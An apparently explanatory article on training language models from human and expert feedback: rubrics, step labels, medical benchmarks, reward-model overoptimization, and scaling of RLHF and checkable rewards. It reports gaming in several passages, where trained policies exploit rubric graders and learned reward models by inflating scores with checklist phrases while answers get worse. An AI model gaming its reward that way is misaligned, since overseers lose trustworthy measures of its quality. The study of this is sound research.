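Users need to be able to observe the result, but that isn't enough. Shoppers in the simulations knew what the model had bought, yet performance eventually declined even in the runs that avoided bad examples for two months. Users can also be sure of something false. If someone insists that Australia's capital is Sydney and the message leads the model to agree, self-distillation would make the model less likely to answer "Canberra" to the next person who asks. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish honest corrections from attempts to manipulate the model.

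Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, because people don't do these things out of politeness. The model could then also learn from mistakes that users discover later, but the developer would have to wait for the evidence and work out which answer caused the problem.

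## Does expert feedback improve accuracy more than lay feedback?

Expert feedback should improve accuracy most on questions where users and non-expert contractors miss errors. Experts judge many answers differently from lay people, but few experiments have trained one model on expert judgments and another on the same number of lay judgments, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Comparisons, step labels and rubrics

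Experts can compare answers, as contractors did for InstructGPT, but a comparison records only which answer is better. A mathematician who labels each step of a solution also shows where it goes wrong. A doctor can write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers to a question, each worth a number of points. A language model can then use the rubric to grade any number of answers, including ones the model being trained has not yet written.

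Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, turn these grades into a reward with the formula

reward = points earned / total of the positive points

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about using ibuprofen for a headache. This invented rubric has 16 positive points:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
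|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol as a safer painkiller | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Says that ibuprofen is safe at normal doses | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Reward | | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Answers B and C contain the same good advice, but C also contains false reassurance that cancels it out. Training with an algorithm such as GRPO would make the model more likely to give answer A and less likely to give answer C.

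Adding up points can hide important differences, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. An answer that gave only the warning would score 0.50, the same as Answer B, which leaves the warning out.

### Marking the faulty step in mathematics

The 800,000 step labels in Davidson and colleagues' mathematics example come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study first released in 2023. People marked the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems as right, wrong or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers used the labels to train a reward model based on GPT-4.

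The reward model estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A single low probability therefore gives the whole solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them falls to 0.10, the score drops to 0.08.

GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the reward model picked one solution per problem. Its picks were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the three methods scored 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, respectively.

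The gain on the main test was 5.8 points, less than the 8 points Davidson and colleagues used to estimate the value of step labels. By their formula, a 5.8-point gain would be equivalent to using a little under five times as much computation.

The first comparison used reward models trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated it with smaller models and identical solutions. The large reward model supplied the labels in place of people. Step labels still did better than outcome labels at every amount of data. An earlier study of school mathematics found little difference between the two methods, perhaps because the problems were easier.

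These results show the value of locating a mistake but not the value of expertise, because the study had no less qualified labellers for comparison. They also apply only to choosing among solutions, because the researchers did not train the model that wrote them.

Work on mathematics has since come to rely less on human step labels because they are so expensive. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes later methods that construct the labels automatically or check steps with formal verification tools. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to check steps by rewarding it only for judging the final outcome correctly. However, a policy trained directly on a learned step checker's scores can exploit them without reasoning any better (*VeriGate*, 2026).

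### How differently experts judge

In MultiPref, a public dataset, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of answers. The experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie. Pairs that divide neither group are probably easier than average, so 9.2% is likely an underestimate of how often experts and crowdworkers prefer opposite answers.

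These differences mostly cancelled out in the averages, and both groups ranked the six models in the same order. The differences could still affect training, because a reward model learns from individual verdicts, but Jha did not train one to test this.

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had three doctors judge 7,034 pairs of medical answers that ordinary users had already compared. The doctors matched the users' choices 60% to 64% of the time. All three doctors agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two doctors agreed about 70% of the time on average, only slightly more often than a doctor agreed with a user. Replacing one user's judgment with one doctor's would change many labels, but much of the change would reflect that doctor's individual taste.

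In a small study in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people rated several models' answers to patients' questions and liked all the models about equally. The ChatGPT answers that five doctors considered more accurate tended to be harder for the lay people to understand. Training on lay ratings could therefore favour a clear answer over a more accurate one.

### Training on experts' criteria

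The experiments closest to a fair test compare rubrics written by experts with rubrics written by language models. Rezaei and colleagues had experts write science and mathematics questions, each with a rubric averaging 18 criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,864 of these questions, using either the experts' rubrics or rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on their medical questions. GPT-5.1 drafted the rubrics, and one version of the training used these drafts. For the other version, one doctor suggested changes to each rubric and a second reviewed them, until both were satisfied.

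| Training questions | Test | Before training | Model's rubrics | Experts' rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | New questions, graded on experts' criteria | 33.6 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| Science and mathematics | Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
| Science and mathematics | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| Medicine | Health conversations (HealthBench) | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
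| Medicine | Hardest HealthBench conversations | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| Medicine | Medical reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
| Medicine | Medical safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |

Experts' rubrics did better on most of these tests, but usually by only a few points. They helped most where experts had also written the grading criteria, so part of that gain came from training for the test. On GPQA and GSM8K, which have known answers, the two kinds of rubric performed almost equally well. The largest gain was 6.9 points on medical reasoning, although Lyu and colleagues caution that improvements in multi-step reasoning were inconsistent.

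The medical experiment may understate the doctors' contribution. GPT-5.1 drafted each rubric after being told which answer most of the doctors preferred, so even the model's rubrics reflect some of the doctors' judgment.

Doctors' work can also be reused. Lyu and colleagues worked with the doctors to condense the rubrics into 119 general principles, such as being open about what a doctor would need to examine in person. GPT-5.1 then used the relevant principles to write rubrics for both the original questions and new ones. A model trained on the original questions with these rubrics scored as well on HealthBench as one trained with the doctors' own revisions (51.1), and adding 16,872 new questions raised the score to 52.9.

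Fixed rubrics can't cover everything a policy will learn to do. Rezaei and colleagues therefore had o3-mini compare the policy's answers with those of an earlier version during training and add criteria for any important differences. This raised the score on the experts' criteria from 39.2 to 41.5, and the GPQA score from 36.2 to 38.1.

Other experiments found no advantage for outside criteria. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), a model improved more when trained with rubrics generated by a copy of its base model than with fixed rubrics from elsewhere. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied only the source of the rubrics and found that a test's own grading criteria were not always the best to train on. Criteria that work well for judging a finished answer may be too coarse to guide a model that still has a lot to learn.

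None of these experiments included rubrics or labels from lay people. *REALM* (2026) varied expertise, but its annotators were simulated. Its method estimates how reliable each annotator is while training the model, and it correctly gave no weight to those who answered almost at random. This could help a developer who has a mixed group of raters and doesn't know which are reliable.

### How models exploit a rubric

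Even an excellent rubric needs a grader, usually another language model. Rezaei and colleagues compared several of these graders' verdicts with people's and found the graders less reliable on the experts' criteria than on everyday ones. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that graders sometimes give credit for information the answer doesn't contain. In the warfarin example, a grader might award three points to an answer that tells the patient to "watch for signs of bleeding" without listing any.

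Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the policy learns which phrases earn points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that, after training on rubrics, the appropriateness of answers fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In medicine, just naming a checklist item earned about a third as much reward as adding substance. Adding correct material that nobody had asked for also increased the reward. Training on a specialist's checklist can therefore produce long answers that mention every item with little explanation.

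### Doctors' standards and HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's main test of health advice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the test has 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries. The article also reports that GPT-4.1 grades the answers and agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other.

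OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for its later reasoning model o3. On the hardest conversations, they scored 0.0% and 31.6%. Scores appear to have risen little since. LLM Reference's results page, *HealthBench*, lists a GPT-5.6 model at 57.0 in June 2026, and LLM Reference gives GPT-5.6 Sol 33.1 on the hardest conversations. But these newer scores are adjusted for length, since a longer answer can meet more criteria, so they aren't directly comparable with o3's.

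A newer test, HealthBench Professional, covers the kinds of tasks clinicians bring to a chatbot. A version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership. LLM Reference reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5 by July 2026. OpenAI designed the test and ran its own models on it. A model can also outscore a doctor by covering more of the listed points, even if the doctor's shorter answer contains no mistakes.

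Doctors define what a good answer is in HealthBench. The scores don't measure how much doctors' feedback contributed to training, since better pretraining or more reasoning could also raise them.

### Clinicians and sensitive conversations

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI train and grade its models when it changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated the models' answers, and advised on the overall approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, in consultation with outside experts, and used the guides to teach the model and measure its progress.

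| Topic | Fewer poor responses than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Fewer poor responses in live use than the August 2025 version of GPT-5, as estimated by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | about 80% |

The clinicians' ratings are better evidence than OpenAI's estimates, which rely on detecting very rare conversations. The ratings cover more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. On an automated test of mental health conversations, the share of good responses rose from 27% to 92%, but the test used the same guides as the training.

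The improvement is large and matters for accuracy, since one aim was to stop the model from affirming delusions. But we can't tell how much of it came from the clinicians' knowledge, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and OpenAI did not report on a version trained with the same effort from general contractors.

### Helping reviewers find mistakes

A developer can also try to make ordinary reviewers more like experts. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that pointed out errors in ChatGPT's code to the people reviewing it. A reviewer may find it easier to check a suspected bug than to search a whole program for one, but may also accept a criticism that is wrong.

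Models can also help identify the answers most worth having experts check. Lightman and colleagues mainly showed their labellers solutions that the current reward model had scored highly but that reached a wrong answer, because each had to contain a mistake the model had missed. In their simulations, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

Experts also save time when a model writes the first draft of a rubric. Two doctors approved 75.3% of GPT-5.1's rubrics after one round of revision. Too much help from a model can do harm, though. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), automated grades agreed less well with people's grades after a language model expanded experts' short criteria with qualifiers and examples.

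Reviewers who rely on a model for help may also end up closer to the lay view than they would alone. The three models Jha tested as judges all agreed more often with crowdworkers than with experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. But in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the best model on one set of cases agreed with doctors 82% of the time, while doctors agreed with each other 77% of the time. No off-the-shelf model matched doctors on all five sets.

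### Disagreement, cost and users' priorities

Experts often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's sensitive conversations agreed 71% to 77% of the time, about the same as InstructGPT's contractors. Pairs of doctors agreed on 38% to 82% of the 50 cases in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), but those cases were chosen to reveal doctors' values. Doctors who disagree about whether to risk surgery can still agree that a dose is ten times too high. Developers can deal with disagreement by taking a majority vote, as Lyu and colleagues did, or by limiting experts' criteria to matters of fact.

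Suppose a specialist recognises the correct answer 80% of the time and a lay rater 60%. If lay raters make their mistakes independently, it takes a majority vote of 17 of them to match the specialist. At $15 an hour each, they would cost $255 for every hour of the specialist's time, which is more than a specialist who charges $100 an hour but less than one who charges $400. But lay raters often share misconceptions. If only 40% of them recognise the correct answer, adding more raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

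Expert feedback can be cheap. Lyu and colleagues paid 111 doctors $24 an hour, about $15,000 in total, or just over $2 a question. But the doctors had only 5.4 minutes a question for three comparisons and at least two reviews of a rubric, so they can't have looked much up. Other projects pay far more. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), for example, offered experts $250 an hour. Care may matter as much as qualifications. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used fewer than 20 trained annotators, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 a comparison. Their labels guided the selection of a much larger dataset, and a reward model trained on 290,000 of the selected comparisons beat the best earlier open reward model, a far larger one.

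Experts and users may also want different things. A doctor may prefer a thorough answer with several warnings, while the patient wants two sentences in plain language. A rubric can accommodate both if experts set the criteria for facts and safety and users set those for tone and length. Lyu and colleagues include a principle that the model should follow a lay user's instructions about language, format and length. Training on the doctors' rubrics also raised the model's creative writing score, as graded by an automated judge, from 13.2 to 55.3, so the medical criteria don't seem to have made it worse at ordinary requests.

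## Do the gains keep growing with more feedback, larger models and more computation?

In pretraining, a base model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as parameters, text and computation grow. Developers can also scale up feedback training by collecting more comparisons and prompts, using a larger reward model or policy, or running reinforcement learning for longer. In most experiments, accuracy improved early and then levelled off, and scaling feedback training further sometimes lowered it. Accuracy has kept rising for much longer with checkable rewards, which a program computes by testing the answer.

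### Smaller gains for larger policies

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models from the Chinese GLM family to find out which parts of RLHF benefit from extra resources. Their policies had about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, reinforcement learning raised the average score on three reasoning tests by 4.4 points for the smallest policy but only 1.9 points for the largest. With a 200-billion-parameter reward model, the gain was also smaller for larger policies.

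These figures may exaggerate the decline, because a model that starts with a higher score has fewer mistakes left to correct. The smallest policy got about 32% right before reinforcement learning, so its 4.4-point gain removed between 6% and 7% of its errors. If the largest policy had started at a hypothetical 70%, its 1.9-point gain would have removed about the same share.

More prompts helped little. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000, but scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly at first and then barely moved. The reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the training was still working.

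For the 9-billion-parameter policy, they also varied the size of the reward model and the number of answers the policy wrote to each prompt during PPO training:

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | 9-billion reward model, 4 answers | 32-billion reward model, 4 answers | 32-billion reward model, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 48.2% | 51.4% | 53.5% | 53.3% |
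| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 27.8% | 30.1% | 32.6% | 33.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 21.0% | 24.0% | 24.3% | 25.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.3% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 71.4% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 69.4% |
| Average | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |

The larger reward model added about a point to the average, and quadrupling the number of answers added almost nothing. MMLU scores, which depend mostly on knowledge from pretraining, did not improve in any of these runs. They ranged from 70.3% to 72.2% with GRPO in place of PPO.

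About 60% of the reward model's training data concerned mathematics and code, where it learned from labels that marked each answer as right or wrong. Some of the gain in reasoning therefore probably came from these labels rather than from human preferences. On AlignBench, a test of general preference, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one had fitted the noise in people's preferences.

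The reinforcement learning itself may be part of the problem. Reasoning scores rose considerably more when the researchers used the same reward models to pick the best of several answers than when they used them for training. The reward models could evidently identify good answers that the training did not make common.

### Why feedback hurt small models and helped large ones

Anthropic's results from 2022, by contrast, seem to show that larger models gain more. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, trained on crowdworkers' comparisons. Without worked examples in the prompt, average test accuracy rose only for the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, and fell for the small ones. Programming scores followed the same pattern, even though the crowdworkers'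 conversations contained hardly any code. On TruthfulQA, the benefit grew with model size. An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), had also reported that modest interventions of this kind helped larger models more.

The results seem to conflict mainly because the two teams started with different models. Anthropic compared its tuned models with raw base models, which had never learned to respond to a question without worked examples, so part of the gain probably came from learning to do so. When the prompt contained worked examples, the large models scored about the same with feedback training as without it. In programming, the untuned model with a well-chosen prompt did slightly better than the feedback-trained model. Hou and colleagues started with models that had already learned to answer questions through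 supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning could not provide that gain again.

The model sizes also barely overlap, since only Anthropic's two largest models had more parameters than the smallest policy in the GLM experiments. Small models may lose accuracy because they forget more of their earlier training during fine-tuning than larger models do. The feedback also suited Anthropic's small models less well. Nearly all the answers its crowdworkers compared came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on few answers like those a small policy produces.

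The two sets of results are consistent if feedback training makes very small models somewhat less accurate, helps models large enough to learn from it, and then helps less as models improve further. Nobody has tested this with one method and one baseline across the whole range from 13 million to 200 billion parameters.

### How chasing a score can make answers worse

In mild overoptimization, the reward rises while test scores stay flat. In more severe cases, the answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study from OpenAI, measured how this happens.

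Having people rate every version of a policy would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on these labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to score well on one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

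In one example, they asked a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and had a small reward model pick the best of several answers. Given 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model also scored well. Given 100, it picked a rambling description of a tornado. The small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, but the averages over many questions followed a smooth curve.

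Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, so that d measures how far training has moved the policy. Under reinforcement learning, the true reward, measured from a starting value of zero, followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to the results. The αd part is the benefit of moving towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The other part is a correction that eventually becomes a growing loss, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training.

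To find the peak, set the slope of the curve to zero:

α − β log d − β = 0

This gives log d = α/β − 1, so the best distance is

d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>

Putting this back into the formula gives a peak reward of βd*. The reward falls back to zero when log d = α/β, which is e (about 2.7) times the best distance. Training beyond that point leaves the policy worse than when it started.

As an invented example, take α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. Then α/β is 2.5, the best distance is e<sup>1.5</sup> = 4.5, and the peak reward is 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.15, the best distance becomes 10.3 and the peak reward 1.55:

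| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward if β = 0.2 | True reward if β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 256 | −0.87 | 1.35 |

The two reward models are equally useful at a distance of 1 and differ only under harder optimization. The experiments roughly followed this pattern, as larger reward models had almost the same α but a lower β, so the peak came later and was higher. A developer who tests a reward model only with light optimization could therefore wrongly conclude that a bigger one isn't worth having.

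In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward rose less for a 6-billion-parameter policy than for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, though it peaked at nearly the same distance for both. They tried only these two sizes, but the result agrees with the GLM experiments.

Methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

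The curve also measures only how far a small reward model departs from a larger "gold" model, which was itself trained on contractors' judgments. If contractors routinely overlook a certain kind of false statement, the gold model probably does too, and a policy that makes such statements more often would not score lower on this measure.

### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

One remedy is to stop early, collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Meta did something similar with its character chatbots, and fell into overoptimization anyway with version 12. If each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance d and starts the curve afresh, the total reward is

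d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example with β = 0.2, one run to a distance of 8 gains 0.67, while two runs of 4 gain 0.89 each, for a total of 1.78. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit of splitting the run from simplifying assumptions and did not test it. It can't keep growing indefinitely as the rounds get shorter.

Anthropic trained two 52-billion-parameter policies, each on about 44,000 comparisons of model answers. The first policy's comparisons all used answers from the initial model, while about two-thirds of the second's used answers from later, better models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so newer comparisons helped more than the same number of older ones.

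Comparisons between answers from later policies were also harder to learn from. The final reward model correctly predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for answers from the initial model and 67% for answers from the latest policies. As a policy improves, the differences between its answers become subtler, and each new comparison provides less information about which answer is better.

### More comparisons and larger reward models

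Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, regardless of model size. A reward model that scores all answers equally has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced this only to 0.686, and four passes to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so new judgments helped far more than repeated training on old ones. Similarly, in the GLM experiments, adding new mathematics questions improved a reward model more than adding further solutions to the same questions.

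Beyond that threshold, more comparisons keep helping, but at a rapidly falling rate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, set an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the fraction of compared answers that are relevant to a new prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit, so a developer with few comparisons gains nothing by letting the policy move further.

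Comparing answers can at most identify the best one among them, so comparing more answers brings diminishing returns, much like picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of answers adds less than the one before.

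If p is 0.5 and K is large, the limit is 3.7σ with 1,000 comparisons and 5.3σ with a million. A thousandfold increase in feedback raises the limit by about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best reward they could reach, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula remains uncertain, but both curves imply steeply diminishing returns. Human feedback could behave somewhat differently, because the labels came from a model and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

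An average can also hide improvements in particular skills. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, using readers' votes as the preferences. They then measured the models' loss on three kinds of comparison:

| What the reward model had to recognise | Effect of more training data |
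|---|---|
| Planted errors, or answers that were irrelevant or incomplete | Steady improvement at every model size |
| The correct answer to a question with a known solution | Steady improvement on all six tests for the largest model, and on none for the smallest |
| The answer that people or GPT-4 liked better | No steady improvement at any size |

Scale thus made reward models better at identifying correct answers but not at predicting judges' tastes. One reason is that large reward models relied less on style. Early in training, a model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when that answer was the longer of the two, but only 57% when it was the shorter. More data raised the second figure without lowering the first. A reward model that no longer favours longer answers can do worse at predicting the choices of judges who still do.

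Stack Exchange may be an unusually good source of feedback. Its readers often have the problem themselves and can try the answer, which most contractors can't do. Models trained on the same number of pairs from Reddit or Quora did worse on nearly every test.

This early training was most useful to developers with few comparisons of their own. With 7,000 further comparisons from trained annotators, it raised the largest reward model's accuracy at recognising correct mathematics answers from 69.9% to 77.2%. With 800,000 comparisons from another source, it raised accuracy from 79.4% to 83.0%. When Wang and colleagues used the reward model in RLHF, results on their in-house evaluations improved by 4% to 8%. These evaluations measured how well the model met people's preferences, so they are weak evidence about accuracy.

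### When more prompts lowered the results

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to improve a ByteDance model with roughly 25 billion parameters by adding about five million prompts to an existing set of one million. The model's overall test score was 37.7 with either set. With the enlarged set, performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then fell.

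The researchers' reward model compared the policy's answer to each new prompt with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant that it rated the policy's answer as better. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many of the highest-scoring ones were worse than the reference and contained patterns that had inflated the score. Adding more prompts of this kind gave the policy more chances to learn such patterns.

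They then kept only the tenth of the new prompts with the lowest scores, which were harder for the policy and harder to exploit, and began training with programming and mathematics. For a larger model with about 150 billion parameters, the two changes together raised the overall score on a difficult set of tests from 34.0 to 35.4. The score for science and mathematics rose from 28.0 to 31.9, while the score for knowledge barely changed (45.6 to 45.5). Increasing the share of new prompts from a tenth to a fifth or a half made the overall results worse.

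The improvement was about as large for the 150-billion-parameter model as for the smaller one. This is consistent with the GLM results because Shen and colleagues measured the gain over ordinary RLHF, not over a model without RLHF. Better prompts may help a large model as much as a small one even if RLHF as a whole helps the large model less.

The ByteDance project also compared several kinds of reward in the same training run:

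| Source of the reward | When test scores stopped improving |
|---|---|
| A program that checks the answer, for example by running code | They improved throughout the training |
| A model that compares the answer with a known solution | After about 2,800 steps |
| A model of preferences, with no known solution | After about 2,100 steps, followed by a decline |

The tasks differed as well as the rewards, since a short story can't be tested by running it, as code can. Even so, the order is what we would expect from overoptimization, because a policy can be trained for longer before its outputs get worse when the reward depends less on a model's scores.

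### How far checkable rewards have gone

The largest gains in accuracy from reinforcement learning have come from rewards of the first kind. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning and no human preferences. The model earned rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%.

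Easier methods would also have produced some of that gain. R1-Zero started as a base model, so part of the early improvement may reflect learning to answer in the right form. It also learned to write much longer reasoning, up to thousands of tokens, so it used more computation on every question. Still, a rise of 62 points is much larger than the few points that RLHF added in the GLM experiments, and people contributed only problems with known solutions or tests.

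The amount of feedback explains part of the difference. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million scored answers. A program can check that many answers at little cost and apply the same standard to all of them. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set out to make such training as predictable as pretraining. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on AI chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

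R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

C is the computation used so far, R<sub>0</sub> is the starting accuracy, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C<sub>mid</sub> is the computation at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C<sub>mid</sub> is 10,000 hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000, so each tripling of computation adds less than the last.

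The researchers fitted the formula to the first half of a run of 100,000 hours, and it closely predicted the second half. They could also see which choices changed the ceiling and which only changed how quickly the model approached it. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, a larger gain than many changes to the algorithm that other researchers had thought important.

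The gains from checkable rewards thus also have a limit for a given model and set of problems. Khatri and colleagues found that this limit was higher for a larger model, so their results don't support the idea that reinforcement learning makes size unimportant, and a developer gets the most from combining a larger model with reinforcement learning.

According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), gains usually flatten towards the ceiling only late in training, with more computation than most projects can afford. Before then, a simpler formula, in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, fits about as well as one with a ceiling. Forecasts from either formula were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computation already used, but less reliable in programming and planning, where training was noisier.

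The computation used for fine-tuning has grown accordingly. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took under 2% of the computation used for pretraining. Training R1-Zero took about 100,000 chip-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. OpenAI increased the computation for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

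### What each stage contributes

DeepSeek did not release R1-Zero as its main product, because the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It built R1 in four stages:

| Stage | What the model learned from |
|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | Thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | Checks of the answers, plus a reward for keeping to one language |
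| 3. Supervised fine-tuning | About 800,000 examples of reasoning, writing and other tasks |
| 4. Reinforcement learning | Checks of the answers, plus reward models for helpfulness and safety |

DeepSeek added rewards based on preferences last, using them only in the final 400 of the fourth stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked teaching the model to exploit them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains this order by saying that newly learned reasoning is fragile and has to be secure before a developer can safely add a less reliable reward.

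DeepSeek found that rewarding the model for reasoning in one language slightly lowered its performance, but kept the reward because people find such reasoning easier to read.

R1-Zero's results show that checkable rewards alone can account for most of a reasoning model's score in competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning contributed much less to a conventional model, the 9-billion-parameter GLM policy. The model averaged 50.7% on five tests after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and the best version of reinforcement learning raised that to 53.9%. About 94% of the final score was in place before reinforcement learning, and even the other 3.2 points came from using a reward model trained partly on answer keys.

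### Feedback from AI models

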